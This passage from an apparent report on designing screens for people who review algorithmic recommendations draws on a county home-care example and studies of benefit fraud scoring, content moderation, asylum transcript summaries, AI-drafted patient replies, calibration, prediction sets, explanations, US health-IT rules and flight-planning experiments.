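Suppose the caseworker reviews the claim on 12 October, and the next review is due in April. Her screen might look like this (all the details are invented):

| Item | What the caseworker sees | Why it is there |
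|---|---|---|
| The rule | Can she wash, dress and cook alone? For each: yes, no or not known | It ties every fact to the decision, and "not known" lets the caseworker admit a gap |
| Cooking | Cannot stand long enough to cook; needs help with meals for at least six weeks (ward nurse, 5 October) | It is the latest evidence on a point that could settle the case |
| Washing and dressing | Managed both alone (home visit, August last year). *Older than the hospital stay* | It is the only evidence on these points, and it may be out of date |
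| Hours of care billed | 14 a week until March, 8 a week since April. *No reason recorded* | The fall could mean that she recovered or that someone else began to help |
| Conflict | The fall in hours suggests recovery; the nurse's letter suggests continuing need | The caseworker can look for an explanation before she chooses between them |
| Help from family | *Nobody has asked* | An answer might explain the fall in hours |
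| Contact | Telephone number, preferred language, date of last conversation | She can fill the gaps with one call |
| Originals | A link beside each entry | She can check the wording and the context |

The nurse's letter is enough to continue the care for now, but it covers only the period to mid-November. If the caseworker calls, she may learn about the daughter's cooking and upcoming move. The cooking would explain the fall in hours even if the claimant hasn't recovered, and the move would suggest that the claimant will soon need more help from the county.

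The table leaves out the 70% score because deciding when to show a recommendation is a separate choice. It also leaves out payment codes, earlier claims and most of the medical history, all of which remain in the full file.

### When a screen holds too much

Every extra item takes time to read and makes the others harder to find, and it may not help the reviewer at all. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system, where software drafted a reply to every patient message. About 80% of the messages received no reply, so most drafts only gave staff more to review.

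The county can test whether the screen is overloaded by using closed files that each contain one decisive fact, such as the nurse's letter. It shows the files to some caseworkers on a screen with eight items and to others on a screen with twenty, then asks each caseworker which facts decided the case. If those with the short screen mention the decisive fact in 45 of 50 files and those with the long one in only 33 of 50, the extra items are making caseworkers miss it. Asking caseworkers whether they like the screen won't reveal this, since people may feel safer with more information even if they don't read it.

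Ordinary use provides weaker evidence. If caseworkers spend the same time on long files as on short ones, they are probably skipping material. If they almost never open an item, it may not be worth including, although click logs don't record what someone took in at a glance.

An item that is rarely useful may still be worth including, because a rare fact can be conclusive. The software can hide such an item when there is nothing to report. A line about a recent hospital stay would then appear only in the few files that record one, and reviewers would not have to read "no recent hospital stay" in all the others.

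### Flags without reasons in the Netherlands

The Dutch childcare benefit officials received no explanation for a high risk score, but they had other information about each family. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, described their work in a July 2020 report. From 2013 the tax authority used a model it had trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared each application with a scorecard of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare, and added up a risk score between 0 and 1.

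Each month, officials received the 100 applications with the highest scores for a manual check. The benefits office told the regulator that its officials in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8, then those with the next-highest scores. An official could look at what the parent had entered, phone the parent, write to ask for documents, or invite the parent to a service desk.

Because the flag came without a reason, the official did not know what to check. If the screen had shown "childcare is 60 kilometres from home", one phone call might have established that the parent worked nearby. An unexplained flag encourages officials to look for any fault, and most files contain one. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a missing signature or a late payment was enough for the tax authority to reclaim all the benefits a family had received. Parents who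 asked which information was wrong often got no answer.

One of the hidden indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials could look up nationality, because it affects which residence rules apply, but they could not know that it had already raised the score. An official who found foreign nationality suspicious could therefore have counted it a second time. A list of reasons would have shown the indicator to everyone who handled a flagged file, and some of them might have objected.

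No one can say how many families such a list would have spared. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims, but Amnesty International treats the model as one part of a larger failure. The rules were harsh, and the tax authority had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection. An official under that pressure might have treated the listed reasons as accusations.

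### One image out of eight

In one case, content moderators at Meta, which owns Instagram, could see what the software had flagged but not the material around it. The case comes from *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina*, a decision by the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation.

In January 2025 an Instagram user posted eight images of text that together formed a poem. The poem criticised Argentina's government and those who would not protest against it. The second image contained two slurs, one for gay men and one for trans women. Meta's software detected that image and sent it to a moderator, who could not see the other seven. The moderator removed it for hateful conduct, and Meta recorded a strike against the user's account. The user appealed, and a second reviewer upheld the removal.

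Meta's rules allow slurs when the writer clearly uses them to condemn hateful speech or in an empowering way. To apply those rules, a moderator has to know how the writer is using the slur, which in this case meant reading the whole poem. The second reviewer had the same restricted view as the first, so the second review was not a safeguard. When the Board took up the case, Meta's policy experts read all eight images and restored the post.

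Reviewers need both the relevant facts and permission to use them. Showing all eight images might not have been enough, because Meta's guidance also discouraged moderators from using context to infer what a writer meant. The Oversight Board concluded that either problem alone would have produced the wrong result.

The Board recommended that moderators see the whole post before they decide. Meta replied in *Poem About Political Protests in Argentina* (2025, last updated in November) that it was assessing whether this was feasible. It argued that moderators can judge many images without the rest of the post, and that longer reviews could create backlogs. It might therefore show the whole post only to teams whose work is known to need context.

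If reading a whole post takes four times as long, a moderator gets through a quarter as many. But many of the posts that need the full view can be identified from the rules. Whenever the software flags a word that the rules permit in some contexts, the moderator needs to see the context. For other posts, small previews of the remaining images might be enough.

### What a summary can get wrong

A language model can shorten a long file, which makes it an obvious answer to an overloaded screen. But the model then chooses which facts the reviewer sees. Suppose the nurse wrote that the claimant is in good spirits, walks with a frame, cannot stand long enough to cook, and needs help with meals for at least six weeks. A summary of her letter could mislead the caseworker in several ways:

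| Error | What the summary might say | How the caseworker could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "She has completed a course of physiotherapy." | Look for the physiotherapy in the letter |
| Omitted fact | "She is in good spirits and walks with a frame." | Read the whole letter |
| Slanted emphasis | "She is recovering well and in good spirits, though she may need some help with meals at first." | Compare the tone and order with the letter |

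The caseworker can check for invented facts by comparing each sentence of the summary with the original. If the summary has ten sentences, she can look for ten passages, and links will take her straight to them. A careful reader may also notice slanted emphasis if she wonders what "some help" means and opens the letter.

Checking a summary's statements against their sources doesn't reveal what the summary leaves out. The summary that mentions only good spirits and a walking frame is accurate, and every link in it leads to a real passage. To discover that it leaves out cooking, the caseworker has to read the original, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

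Designers can make some omissions easier to notice. If the summary must answer each of the county's three questions, the line on cooking will either contain the nurse's opinion or read "nothing found", and a caseworker who sees "nothing found" knows to check the original for information on cooking. Software can also highlight passages of the original that the summary doesn't draw on, so she can skim those first. Neither method catches every error, since the model may miss the passage on cooking, or link to it and still misstate it.

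The county could also send the summary to the claimant, who knows what she told the county and may notice if the summary leaves something out. This would help less with a nurse's letter that she has never read.

### The UK's asylum summaries

The UK Home Office tried such summaries on asylum claims, where an interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more. According to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), a language model condensed each transcript into a short document for the official who would decide the claim. The pilot had two eight-week phases in 2024. The first had 60 decision-makers with the tool and 15 without it, and the second had 45 with it and 15 without. Across both phases, the pilot logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

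Decision-makers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Some interviewees said they saved little time because the summary had no references to where in the transcript its information came from. The designers had left these out to keep the pilot technically simple.

Technical specialists checked every summary before a decision-maker saw it, and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore tested only the summaries that passed this check. The 23 minutes do not include the specialists' time.

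After the first phase, 26 of the 60 users answered a survey. Most (77%) said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% (about 11 people) thought it gave them the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in it. The 42% figure does not show whether the others wanted more information or less.

The Home Office found no sign that the tool changed the quality of decisions. Quality checkers reviewed a sample from each group and upheld a similar proportion. This is weak evidence, because the evaluation does not give the sample size, and even a large sample might have missed a real decline. If checkers normally uphold 90% of decisions and had checked all 429 logged cases, a standard statistical test would still have missed a fall to 80% about a third of the time.

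The evaluators also interviewed 11 users, none of whom felt that the summary had influenced their decisions, but a user who never learned of an omitted fact could not report its effect. The Home Office's *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, describes the tool as an aid that decision-makers cannot use to decide a claim. A legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, instead stresses that the tool creates new text for the decision-maker to consider, whereas an index would only organise the existing material. The opinion is more convincing, because an official can make every decision personally and still rely on a document that leaves out the decisive sentence.

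Errors may also fall more heavily on some applicants. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a campaign paper, warns that summaries are riskier when the applicant's first language is not English. The warning is plausible, but the pilot could not settle it because there were too few cases to compare every group of applicants. Outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly between the pilot's groups.

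### AI-drafted replies to patients

Doctors face a similar task when software drafts their replies to patients' messages, since a draft can contain a false statement or leave out a necessary warning. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how often doctors notice these errors. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the PcMED Project's digest of the study, gives the main figures. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it.

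On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. For each draft, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error, so one unusually difficult error can't explain the result. Only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use.

This small simulation included only four errors and did not measure how many mistakes the same physicians would have made writing their own replies. It is still direct evidence that people who can edit a draft do not always correct its errors. One reason, according to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), may be that less obvious alternatives are harder to think of once a person has a plausible answer. A doctor who reads a fluent draft may start improving its wording without asking what a good reply would have included.

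In real clinics, many drafts go unused. The New York professionals used only 19.4% of theirs, although better instructions to the model raised the rate from 12% to 20%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts and also reports low use in real-world pilots, where clinicians edited almost every draft they sent. Low use limits the harm, but it does not show that clinicians catch errors, because they may discard one draft for being too long and send another that contains a mistake.

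A larger study compared AI drafts with real replies in 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors at a rural health system, and it suggests that missing context is part of the problem. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply from scratch. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that the drafts often missed clinical context. Giving the model the patient's latest assessment should help, and several studies in the scoping review recommend adding this kind of context. But it would not help a doctor notice what the model still left out, because for that the doctor needs the relevant part of the patient's record beside the draft.

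### Testing a summary against the full file

Before the county relies on summaries, it can test whether they change decisions. It can have three caseworkers separately decide each of a set of closed files, two using the full file and one using the summary. The caseworkers should be similar in experience and in how often they usually stop care, and should take turns in each role, so that differences between them aren't mistaken for an effect of the summary. No caseworker should see the same file twice.

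The second full-file reader is needed because caseworkers disagree even when they read the same material. Suppose two people with the full file reach different decisions on 15% of claims, while one with the summary and one with the full file differ on 22%. The summary then accounts for about 7 percentage points of the disagreement. With 100 files, chance could easily produce a gap that size, but with 400 files chance would produce it only about 1% of the time.

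The direction of the changes also matters, because if readers of the summary stop care more often, the summaries may be leaving out evidence of need. Independent assessors can then read the full file wherever the decisions differ and identify the cause: an invented fact, an omission, a slant, or an honest disagreement about the same evidence. The county should look separately at claimants who spoke through an interpreter and at files whose outcome depends on an unusual fact, because a good average result can hide failures in either group.

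In daily use, caseworkers would have the summary and a link to the file, so the county should repeat the test with the link available and record who opens the file. If decisions improve only among the people who open it, the summary is useful as a guide to the file but can't replace it.

Having three people read each of 400 files may be too much for a small office. A smaller test uses seeded cases, which contain a known error, to measure how often reviewers catch it. Staff take 40 accurate summaries and delete the decisive fact from half of them. If caseworkers reach the right decision on 18 of the 20 complete summaries but only 7 of the 20 altered ones, the link to the original is not protecting claimants from omissions. The county would then do better to show the nurse's own sentence on the screen.

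## Telling the reviewer what the model cannot see and where it fails

The home-care screen has so far left out the model's score. Once the county shows it, the caseworker has to judge how well a score of 70% fits the individual claimant, so she needs to know what information the model used, what it lacked and where it tends to go wrong.

Some of the model's limits are the same for every file. The developer may have trained it only on people over 65, intended it only for routine renewals, or found that it makes more mistakes about claimants who live with relatives. Other limits depend on the case. An input may be missing, the claimant may be unlike anyone in the training data, or the model's probabilities may not clearly favor one answer.

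A reviewer can rarely do much with a general warning about a model's limits. Suppose a notice says that the model wrongly predicts recovery for 20% of claimants who need support and live alone, and for 30% of those who need support and live with relatives. A caseworker with forty claimants in the second group knows to be careful, but not which scores are wrong. If she lowers all forty scores by the same amount, she is making by hand a correction the developer could have made in the model. A notice that a particular score does not reflect last week's hospital letter is more useful because it shows her which file to open and what to read in it.

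A model's general limits are more useful to the people who choose it and decide where to use it than to the caseworkers who review its outputs. If county managers know that a model was trained on people aged 65 and over, they can avoid using it for younger claimants. If they use it for everyone, the software can check each claimant's age against the training data and warn the caseworker only when the claimant is younger, for example with "This claimant is 41; the model was trained on people aged 65 and over."

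### Two notices for the home-care claim

The county could teach the general notice in training and keep it behind a link on the screen. It might look like this (the details are invented):

| Item | General notice |
|---|---|
| What the score predicts | Whether an independent assessor would find that the claimant can wash, dress and cook alone |
| Whom the model learned from | 9,000 people aged 65 and over whose care this county reviewed between 2019 and 2023 |
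| Intended use | Routine renewals; not first claims |
| What it never uses | Hospital letters, help from family, anything claimants say by telephone |
| Known errors | It wrongly predicts recovery for 12% of claimants who still need care, and for 21% of those who need an interpreter |

The notice for this claimant, on 12 October, would be different:

| Kind of limit | Notice in this case |
|---|---|
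| Missing input | The score does not use the ward nurse's letter of 5 October. Of past claimants with this score who had just left hospital, 28 in 100 no longer needed care |
| Old input | The latest assessment of washing and dressing dates from August last year, before the hospital stay |
| Doubtful input | The fall in billed hours raised the score. Nobody has recorded why the hours fell |
| Unusual case | No. The training data include 140 people with similar records |

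The figure of 28 in 100 comes from past claimants with the same score, which keeps the caseworker from counting the news in the letter twice. Where the county has too few such claimants, the notice should state that the size of the effect is unknown.

Some of these warnings don't require knowing what the model lacks. Software can check whether an input is blank, predates a recent event or falls outside the range in the training data. It can also withhold a score. *It depends* (Zając, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes a real-world evaluation of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease in which 21% of cases turned out to be ungradable. Withholding a score leaves work for someone else, but a clinic can plan for that more easily than for a confident answer based on a blurred photograph.

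### The house-price experiment

Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of notices about missing inputs in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*. They recruited 664 US adults through social media and Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Of these, 172 said they had spent a lot of time browsing homes for sale.

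Each participant estimated the sale prices of 24 houses in an unnamed town. They saw eight facts about each house and a model's prediction of its price. The model used only five of those facts, leaving out the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the house's material and finish. Participants learned the true price after each of the first 12 houses. They got no feedback on the last 12, which supplied the main results. The researchers chose the houses so that including the missing facts would raise the model's prediction for half of them and lower it for the other half, so participants could not succeed just by guessing higher than the model.

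One group received no notice about the missing facts. A second group received one notice naming all three facts at the start of practice. The third group received the same notice at the start and again beside every house, with the three facts highlighted in yellow and a suggestion to take them into account.

The repeated notice changed how people reached their estimates. The researchers tried to reproduce the estimates with a formula that used only the model's prediction and the three missing facts. The formula's squared error was almost half as large in the group with the repeated notice, so this group relied more on that combination. The whole reduction came from experienced participants. Without the repeated notice, they seem to have relied more on their own reading of all eight facts, and one participant dismissed the predictions because the model was missing information. With it, some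 described starting from the model's price and adjusting it for the bathrooms and the finish. Less experienced participants also gave the finish rating more weight with the repeated notice.

The notices did not significantly improve accuracy. Participants came closer to the true price than the model did, by an average of $17,466 with no notice, $15,560 with the single notice and $20,226 with repeated notices, but chance could explain the higher last figure. Less experienced participants who received only the single notice made larger errors than those who received none. Knowing that the model was missing something may have led them to adjust its predictions badly. Reminders beside each house, which named the facts the model lacked, appeared to remove this harm.

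Participants may have gained little because they had little left to learn. They could read eight facts in a few seconds, and they learned from the practice prices which ones mattered. When asked how they made their estimates, 80% mentioned at least one of the missing facts, including people who had never received a notice. A caseworker may have hundreds of pages to read and rarely finds out whether she was right. A notice could help her more than it helped these participants, though nobody can tell from this experiment.

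The harm to less experienced participants also needs a second test. Each person gave 12 estimates, but the analysis accounted for differences between houses and not between people, which can make a chance result look significant.

The type of heating shows why a list of missing inputs can mislead. Adding the finish rating to the model would have raised its accuracy by 6.2 percentage points, but adding the type of heating would have raised it by only 0.8, because the other facts already gave most of the same information. The notice listed the two as if they mattered equally. During practice, less experienced participants who had seen the notice used the heating differently from those who had not, and the difference disappeared after they had seen the true prices. Caseworkers seldom get that kind of correction, so their notices should leave out missing facts that add little, or say that they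 add little.

### What to do with the missing fact

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (2025), a later paper by Balakrishnan and colleagues, reported more success. Participants forecast product demand with an algorithm's help, and sometimes had useful information that it lacked. Telling them which facts the algorithm used reduced their errors by 25%. In another experiment, the researchers steered participants away from averaging their own forecast with the algorithm's. Participants instead used their private information only to decide how far to move from the algorithm's number, and their errors fell by 34%.

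The second approach gives people a procedure as well as a fact. This may matter because the radiologists who knew their AI had read only the X-ray still combined the evidence badly. For the home-care claim, the screen could display the question "How far does the nurse's letter change the 70%?" The caseworker would then be less likely to form a second opinion from the same old records and average it with the 70%. But the question makes the recommendation her starting point, which may discourage her from thinking about the claimant first. It also suits a numerical forecast better than a yes-or-no decision.

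### Confidence that matches the outcomes

A model can also indicate doubt through its probabilities. If these are calibrated, about 70% of the cases scored 70% turn out as predicted:

$$P(Y=1 \mid s=0.7)=0.7$$

Here $s$ is the score and $Y=1$ means the claimant no longer needs care. The county can check this by grouping past claims with similar scores and counting the outcomes. In a yes-or-no decision, a score near 50% leaves the most doubt.

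A calibrated score is right on average across everyone who receives it, but it can be wrong for particular groups or individuals. In the invented county example, the 70% score is perfectly calibrated, but it combines a 28% chance for claimants just out of hospital with a 76% chance for the rest. A model whose records end last month can give a calibrated 95% to someone who broke a hip yesterday. Low confidence therefore can't replace a warning about missing inputs.

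Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested whether people use an AI's confidence scores well. Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with the help of an AI's prediction. When they saw the AI's confidence, they followed its predictions more readily where confidence was high, but their decisions didn't become more accurate. The researchers suggest that any improvement may depend on whether people have enough knowledge that the AI lacks to correct its errors.

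Recent theory supports this explanation. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study a decision-maker who is unsure how good each source of information is. They find that if the person's and the AI's errors are negatively correlated, meaning that one tends to be right where the other is wrong, the decision-maker can combine the two sources in a way that guarantees better results on average.

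Suppose a caseworker and a model are each right in 70 of 100 yes-or-no claims. If they are wrong about the same 30, they never disagree, and neither can correct the other. If they are wrong about different claims, they disagree 60 times, and one of them is right each time. The county should then find out which of them is usually right in each kind of claim. It already has the data if it asked caseworkers to judge past files without the score. A notice could then read, "When caseworkers disagreed with the score about someone just out of hospital, the caseworkers were right in 8 of 10 claims." This is more useful than an accuracy figure for the model alone.

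### Prediction sets

A system can also show uncertainty by replacing the single recommendation with a prediction set, a short list of answers built to contain the right one at a stated rate. The usual method, conformal prediction, sets the cut-off for the list based on how much probability the model gave to the right answer in past cases.

Suppose the county must choose between stopping care, fewer hours, the same hours and more hours, and wants the set to contain the right answer 90% of the time. It takes 99 past claims that were not part of the training data and for which an assessor has established the right answer. For each claim, it subtracts the probability that the model gave to the right answer from 1. A result near 0 means that the model gave that answer nearly all the probability. The county sorts the 99 results from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, which it calls $q$. For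 a new claim with records $x$, the set contains every answer $y$ that satisfies

$$1-p_y(x)\le q$$

where $p_y(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to that answer. If $q$ is 0.85, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 15%:

| Claimant | Stop care | Fewer hours | Same hours | More hours | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 5% | 2% | 1% | Stop care |
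| B | 70% | 18% | 9% | 3% | Stop care, fewer hours |
| C | 35% | 30% | 25% | 10% | Stop care, fewer hours, same hours |

A longer set shows more doubt, and the caseworker doesn't have to interpret a percentage. The 90% holds even if the model's own probabilities are poorly calibrated, as long as new claims come from the same mix as the 99. But it is another average, so the sets might contain the right answer 95% of the time for most claimants and only 60% of the time for those just out of hospital. If claimant B is the woman with the nurse's letter, the right answer may be "same hours", which is not in her set.

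Experiments on prediction sets have had mixed results. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial in which people were more accurate with sets that grew and shrank with the model's uncertainty than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compares prediction sets with a single best guess and with a fixed-length list. The sets were no better, and sometimes worse, for easy images, but they helped somewhat with images unlike the training data, especially when the set was small.

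*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) reports a study of 2,751 participants in which people who had to choose an answer from the prediction set did better than those who could choose outside it. That restriction makes sense for labelling images, where the person and the model have the same picture. It would be a bad rule for the county, because the nurse's letter can make an excluded answer the right one. A caseworker restricted to B's set would have to cut care that the claimant still needs.

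### When explanations help

An explanation shows what contributed to an output, such as a list of the factors that raised and lowered a score, or a heat map of the parts of an image that affected the result. It can help a reviewer find a false input or a reason that no longer applies. In Allegheny County, a line reading "earlier referrals: 0" might have exposed the faulty data feed to a screener who had just read about three referrals. In the home-care claim, "billed hours fell" is useful to a caseworker who knows the daughter has been cooking.

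In both examples, the reviewer supplies a fact that the explanation cannot, because software computes explanations from the model and its inputs. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measured this in a simulated radiology task of deciding whether to order a biopsy. The model's features contained a good deal of information that would have improved the decisions, but the explanations added little by themselves. The simulated decisions came from a rule applied to real radiology reports, so the study measured the information available, not how doctors react to explanations.

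Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, and did not improve their accuracy. It is easy to find a plausible reason for a wrong answer, and someone who reads that reason may feel that she has checked the answer.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether explanations would reveal a biased model. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Some predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The explanations were heat maps over the patient's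 chest X-ray, which for the biased models highlighted areas unrelated to the disease.

| What the clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The explanations did not increase the harm, but they did not reliably protect against it either, even though the highlighted areas should have looked wrong to a clinician. Someone reading a heat map has to work out that an odd highlight means the model is using a bad rule. A plain notice such as "this model predicts pneumonia for nearly everyone over 80" would leave less to work out, but someone has to discover the bias first.

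Explanations also have to fit the reviewer's work. For *Sibyl* (2021), Zytek, Liu and colleagues spent a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a risk score for child-welfare calls. The model used 461 inputs to estimate how likely a child was to be removed from home within two years, and converted the result to a score from 1 to 20. Teams spent five to ten minutes on each case, mostly going over its details, and usually decided after a minute or two of discussion.

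Zytek and colleagues designed five displays and recommended one that listed the factors behind the child's score, because the teams already weighed facts that made abuse more likely against facts that made it less likely. The recommendation is based on interviews and a user study whose participants included 13 experts, so the evidence is mainly about usability. They also warn that explanations can themselves cause cognitive biases. Listing the factors also can't fix a mismatch between the score and the team's decision. The team has to decide whether to investigate a call, but the score predicts removal from home, which also depends on what investigators and courts do later.

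In design sessions with 13 radiologists at seven sites in Denmark and Kenya, Zając and colleagues also found that the right explanation depended on the type of clinic, the radiologist's expertise and the patient. Junior and senior radiologists may therefore need different displays for the same X-ray.

### Explaining a model's bias in parole decisions

An explanation can also describe a general limit of the model, such as bias against an ethnic group. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested such an explanation with 48 people who had no expertise in parole. Each participant decided cases without AI help, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers based the cases on real criminal records from Florida, altered so that race and sex no longer predicted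 reoffending.

Participants were about 60% accurate whether they decided alone, with the AI, or with the AI and the chart. The gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates averaged 27 percentage points when they decided alone, 17 with the AI and 11 when the chart was added. The gap between men and women also shrank. Participants agreed with the AI about as often with the chart as without it (57% and 59%), and they rated the system with the chart as harder to use. Daish and colleagues conclude that the chart made decisions fairer.

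The design gives a strong reason to doubt this. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and fewer decisions produce larger gaps by chance. Someone who is 60% accurate for both groups will show an average gap of about 27 points over four decisions per group, about 19 over eight and about 14 over sixteen. The results follow almost the same pattern, so the number of decisions could explain the whole improvement. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not matter, but this arithmetic suggests they did. Repeating the study with the same number of decisions in each condition would settle the question.

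The AI was also simulated. Its recommendations were right exactly half the time, and the charts showed randomly generated bias, so participants had no real bias to correct. Even an accurate chart would not have shown them which recommendations were wrong, which is the usual difficulty with telling reviewers about a model's general limits.

### Labels and US rules

Hospitals have a format for describing a model's general limits. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels* (Sendak and colleagues, 2020) proposed a one-page sheet based on the information that comes with medicines. It covers what the model predicts, how it works, how well it performed in tests, when to use it and when not to. The label's value depends on the evidence behind it, however, and Zając and colleagues cite a review of 100 AI radiology products approved for sale in Europe,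 which found that 64 had no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy.

US rules made something similar compulsory for a short time. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record systems. From January 2025, its HTI-1 rule required developers to give users access to 31 facts, called "source attributes", about each predictive tool they supplied, including its intended use, training data, known risks and test performance. According to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*, the aim was to give clinicians a consistent set of information for judging whether an algorithm was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

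ONC has now withdrawn the requirement through a new rule, HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) explains that the rule removes all the source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for some provisions that start on 1 January 2027. ONC presents the changes as a way to reduce costs for developers. The American Hospital Association had asked it to keep the disclosures, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

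*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued by the Food and Drug Administration on 29 January, explains which software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the developer intends clinicians to be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation. The guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the condition in ways other than those it describes.

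The guidance recommends that developers meet the condition by stating the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the inputs it needs. They should also describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies, including any groups of patients for whom its performance is untested or varies widely. Besides this general information about the model, the guidance recommends that the output include relevant facts about the individual patient and any unknowns, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

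The exemption also excludes software that analyses medical images, so an X-ray classifier remains a device however well its output is explained. Software for patients or their families is excluded too. So is software for urgent decisions, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. A legal commentary in the National Law Review points out that "time-critical" could describe many healthcare settings.

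The FDA's test concerns what a developer intends and discloses, which is easier to check than what clinicians do. The physicians who missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts could have checked every one. A hospital therefore can't treat the exemption as evidence that its staff review recommendations well.

Neither set of rules is likely to cover the county, because its model predicts whether someone qualifies for a service rather than recommending a diagnosis or treatment. The county can still use both as a checklist when it buys a model. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) notes that developers' customer contracts may still impose duties after the federal requirement ends. The county could ask in its contract for the old source attributes, error rates for its own claimants, and software that reports missing or unexpected inputs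 in each file.

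## Choosing how and when to show the recommendation

The county now has a screen of facts, a notice about the model's limits and a score of 70%. It could leave the score off the screen and show only the facts, or it could show the score as a recommendation. The software could also wait for the caseworker's own answer and criticise it, or set out the evidence for and against each decision. On the home-care claim, the four forms might look like this:

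| Form | What the caseworker sees |
|---|---|
| Facts only | "Cannot stand long enough to cook (ward nurse, 5 October)", with the other entries from the file |
| Recommendation | "70% chance that she no longer needs care. Suggested decision: stop" |
| Critique | Nothing until she enters "stop", then "The ward nurse wrote on 5 October that the claimant cannot stand long enough to cook" |
| Evidence for and against | For stopping: billed hours fell from 14 to 8 a week. Against stopping: the nurse's letter |

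The county also has to decide whether the caseworker sees any of this before or after she makes up her mind. Aviation researchers tested these choices in the 1990s, and their experiments are still the clearest evidence of how a display changes the way people think about a case.

### Three versions of a flight planner

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots a tool for rerouting a flight around bad weather. The pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Ten of them used each version of the tool:

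| Version | What the computer did |
|---|---|
| Sketching | Worked out fuel, arrival time and altitudes for a route that the pilot drew |
| On request | Also found a route when the pilot asked for one and set limits on turbulence and rain |
| Automatic | Also displayed a suggested route as soon as the case opened |

All the pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order. In one case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio had to avoid scattered thunderstorms. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, so the automatic version suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that might grow together. One pilot using the sketching version chose that route, as did three using the on-request version and four using the automatic version.

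*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the study by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan as another. The ratio comes from four pilots who accepted the plan with that design and one who accepted it with the other. If the two designs had the same effect, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 30% of the time.

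The better evidence is what the pilots looked at and said as they worked. In an earlier case, where a storm blocked a flight from Portland to the Chicago area, 18 of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer chose the one it suggested. Only two of the ten sketchers chose it, and six chose routes further from the storm. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. To draw the next leg of the route, the sketchers had to zoom in on the map, where they could see how close the storm was, and some began to ask what would happen if it moved. Most of the others looked at the whole route on a national map and decided it was fine. Both routes were reasonable, but drawing a route made pilots consider a risk that the others overlooked.

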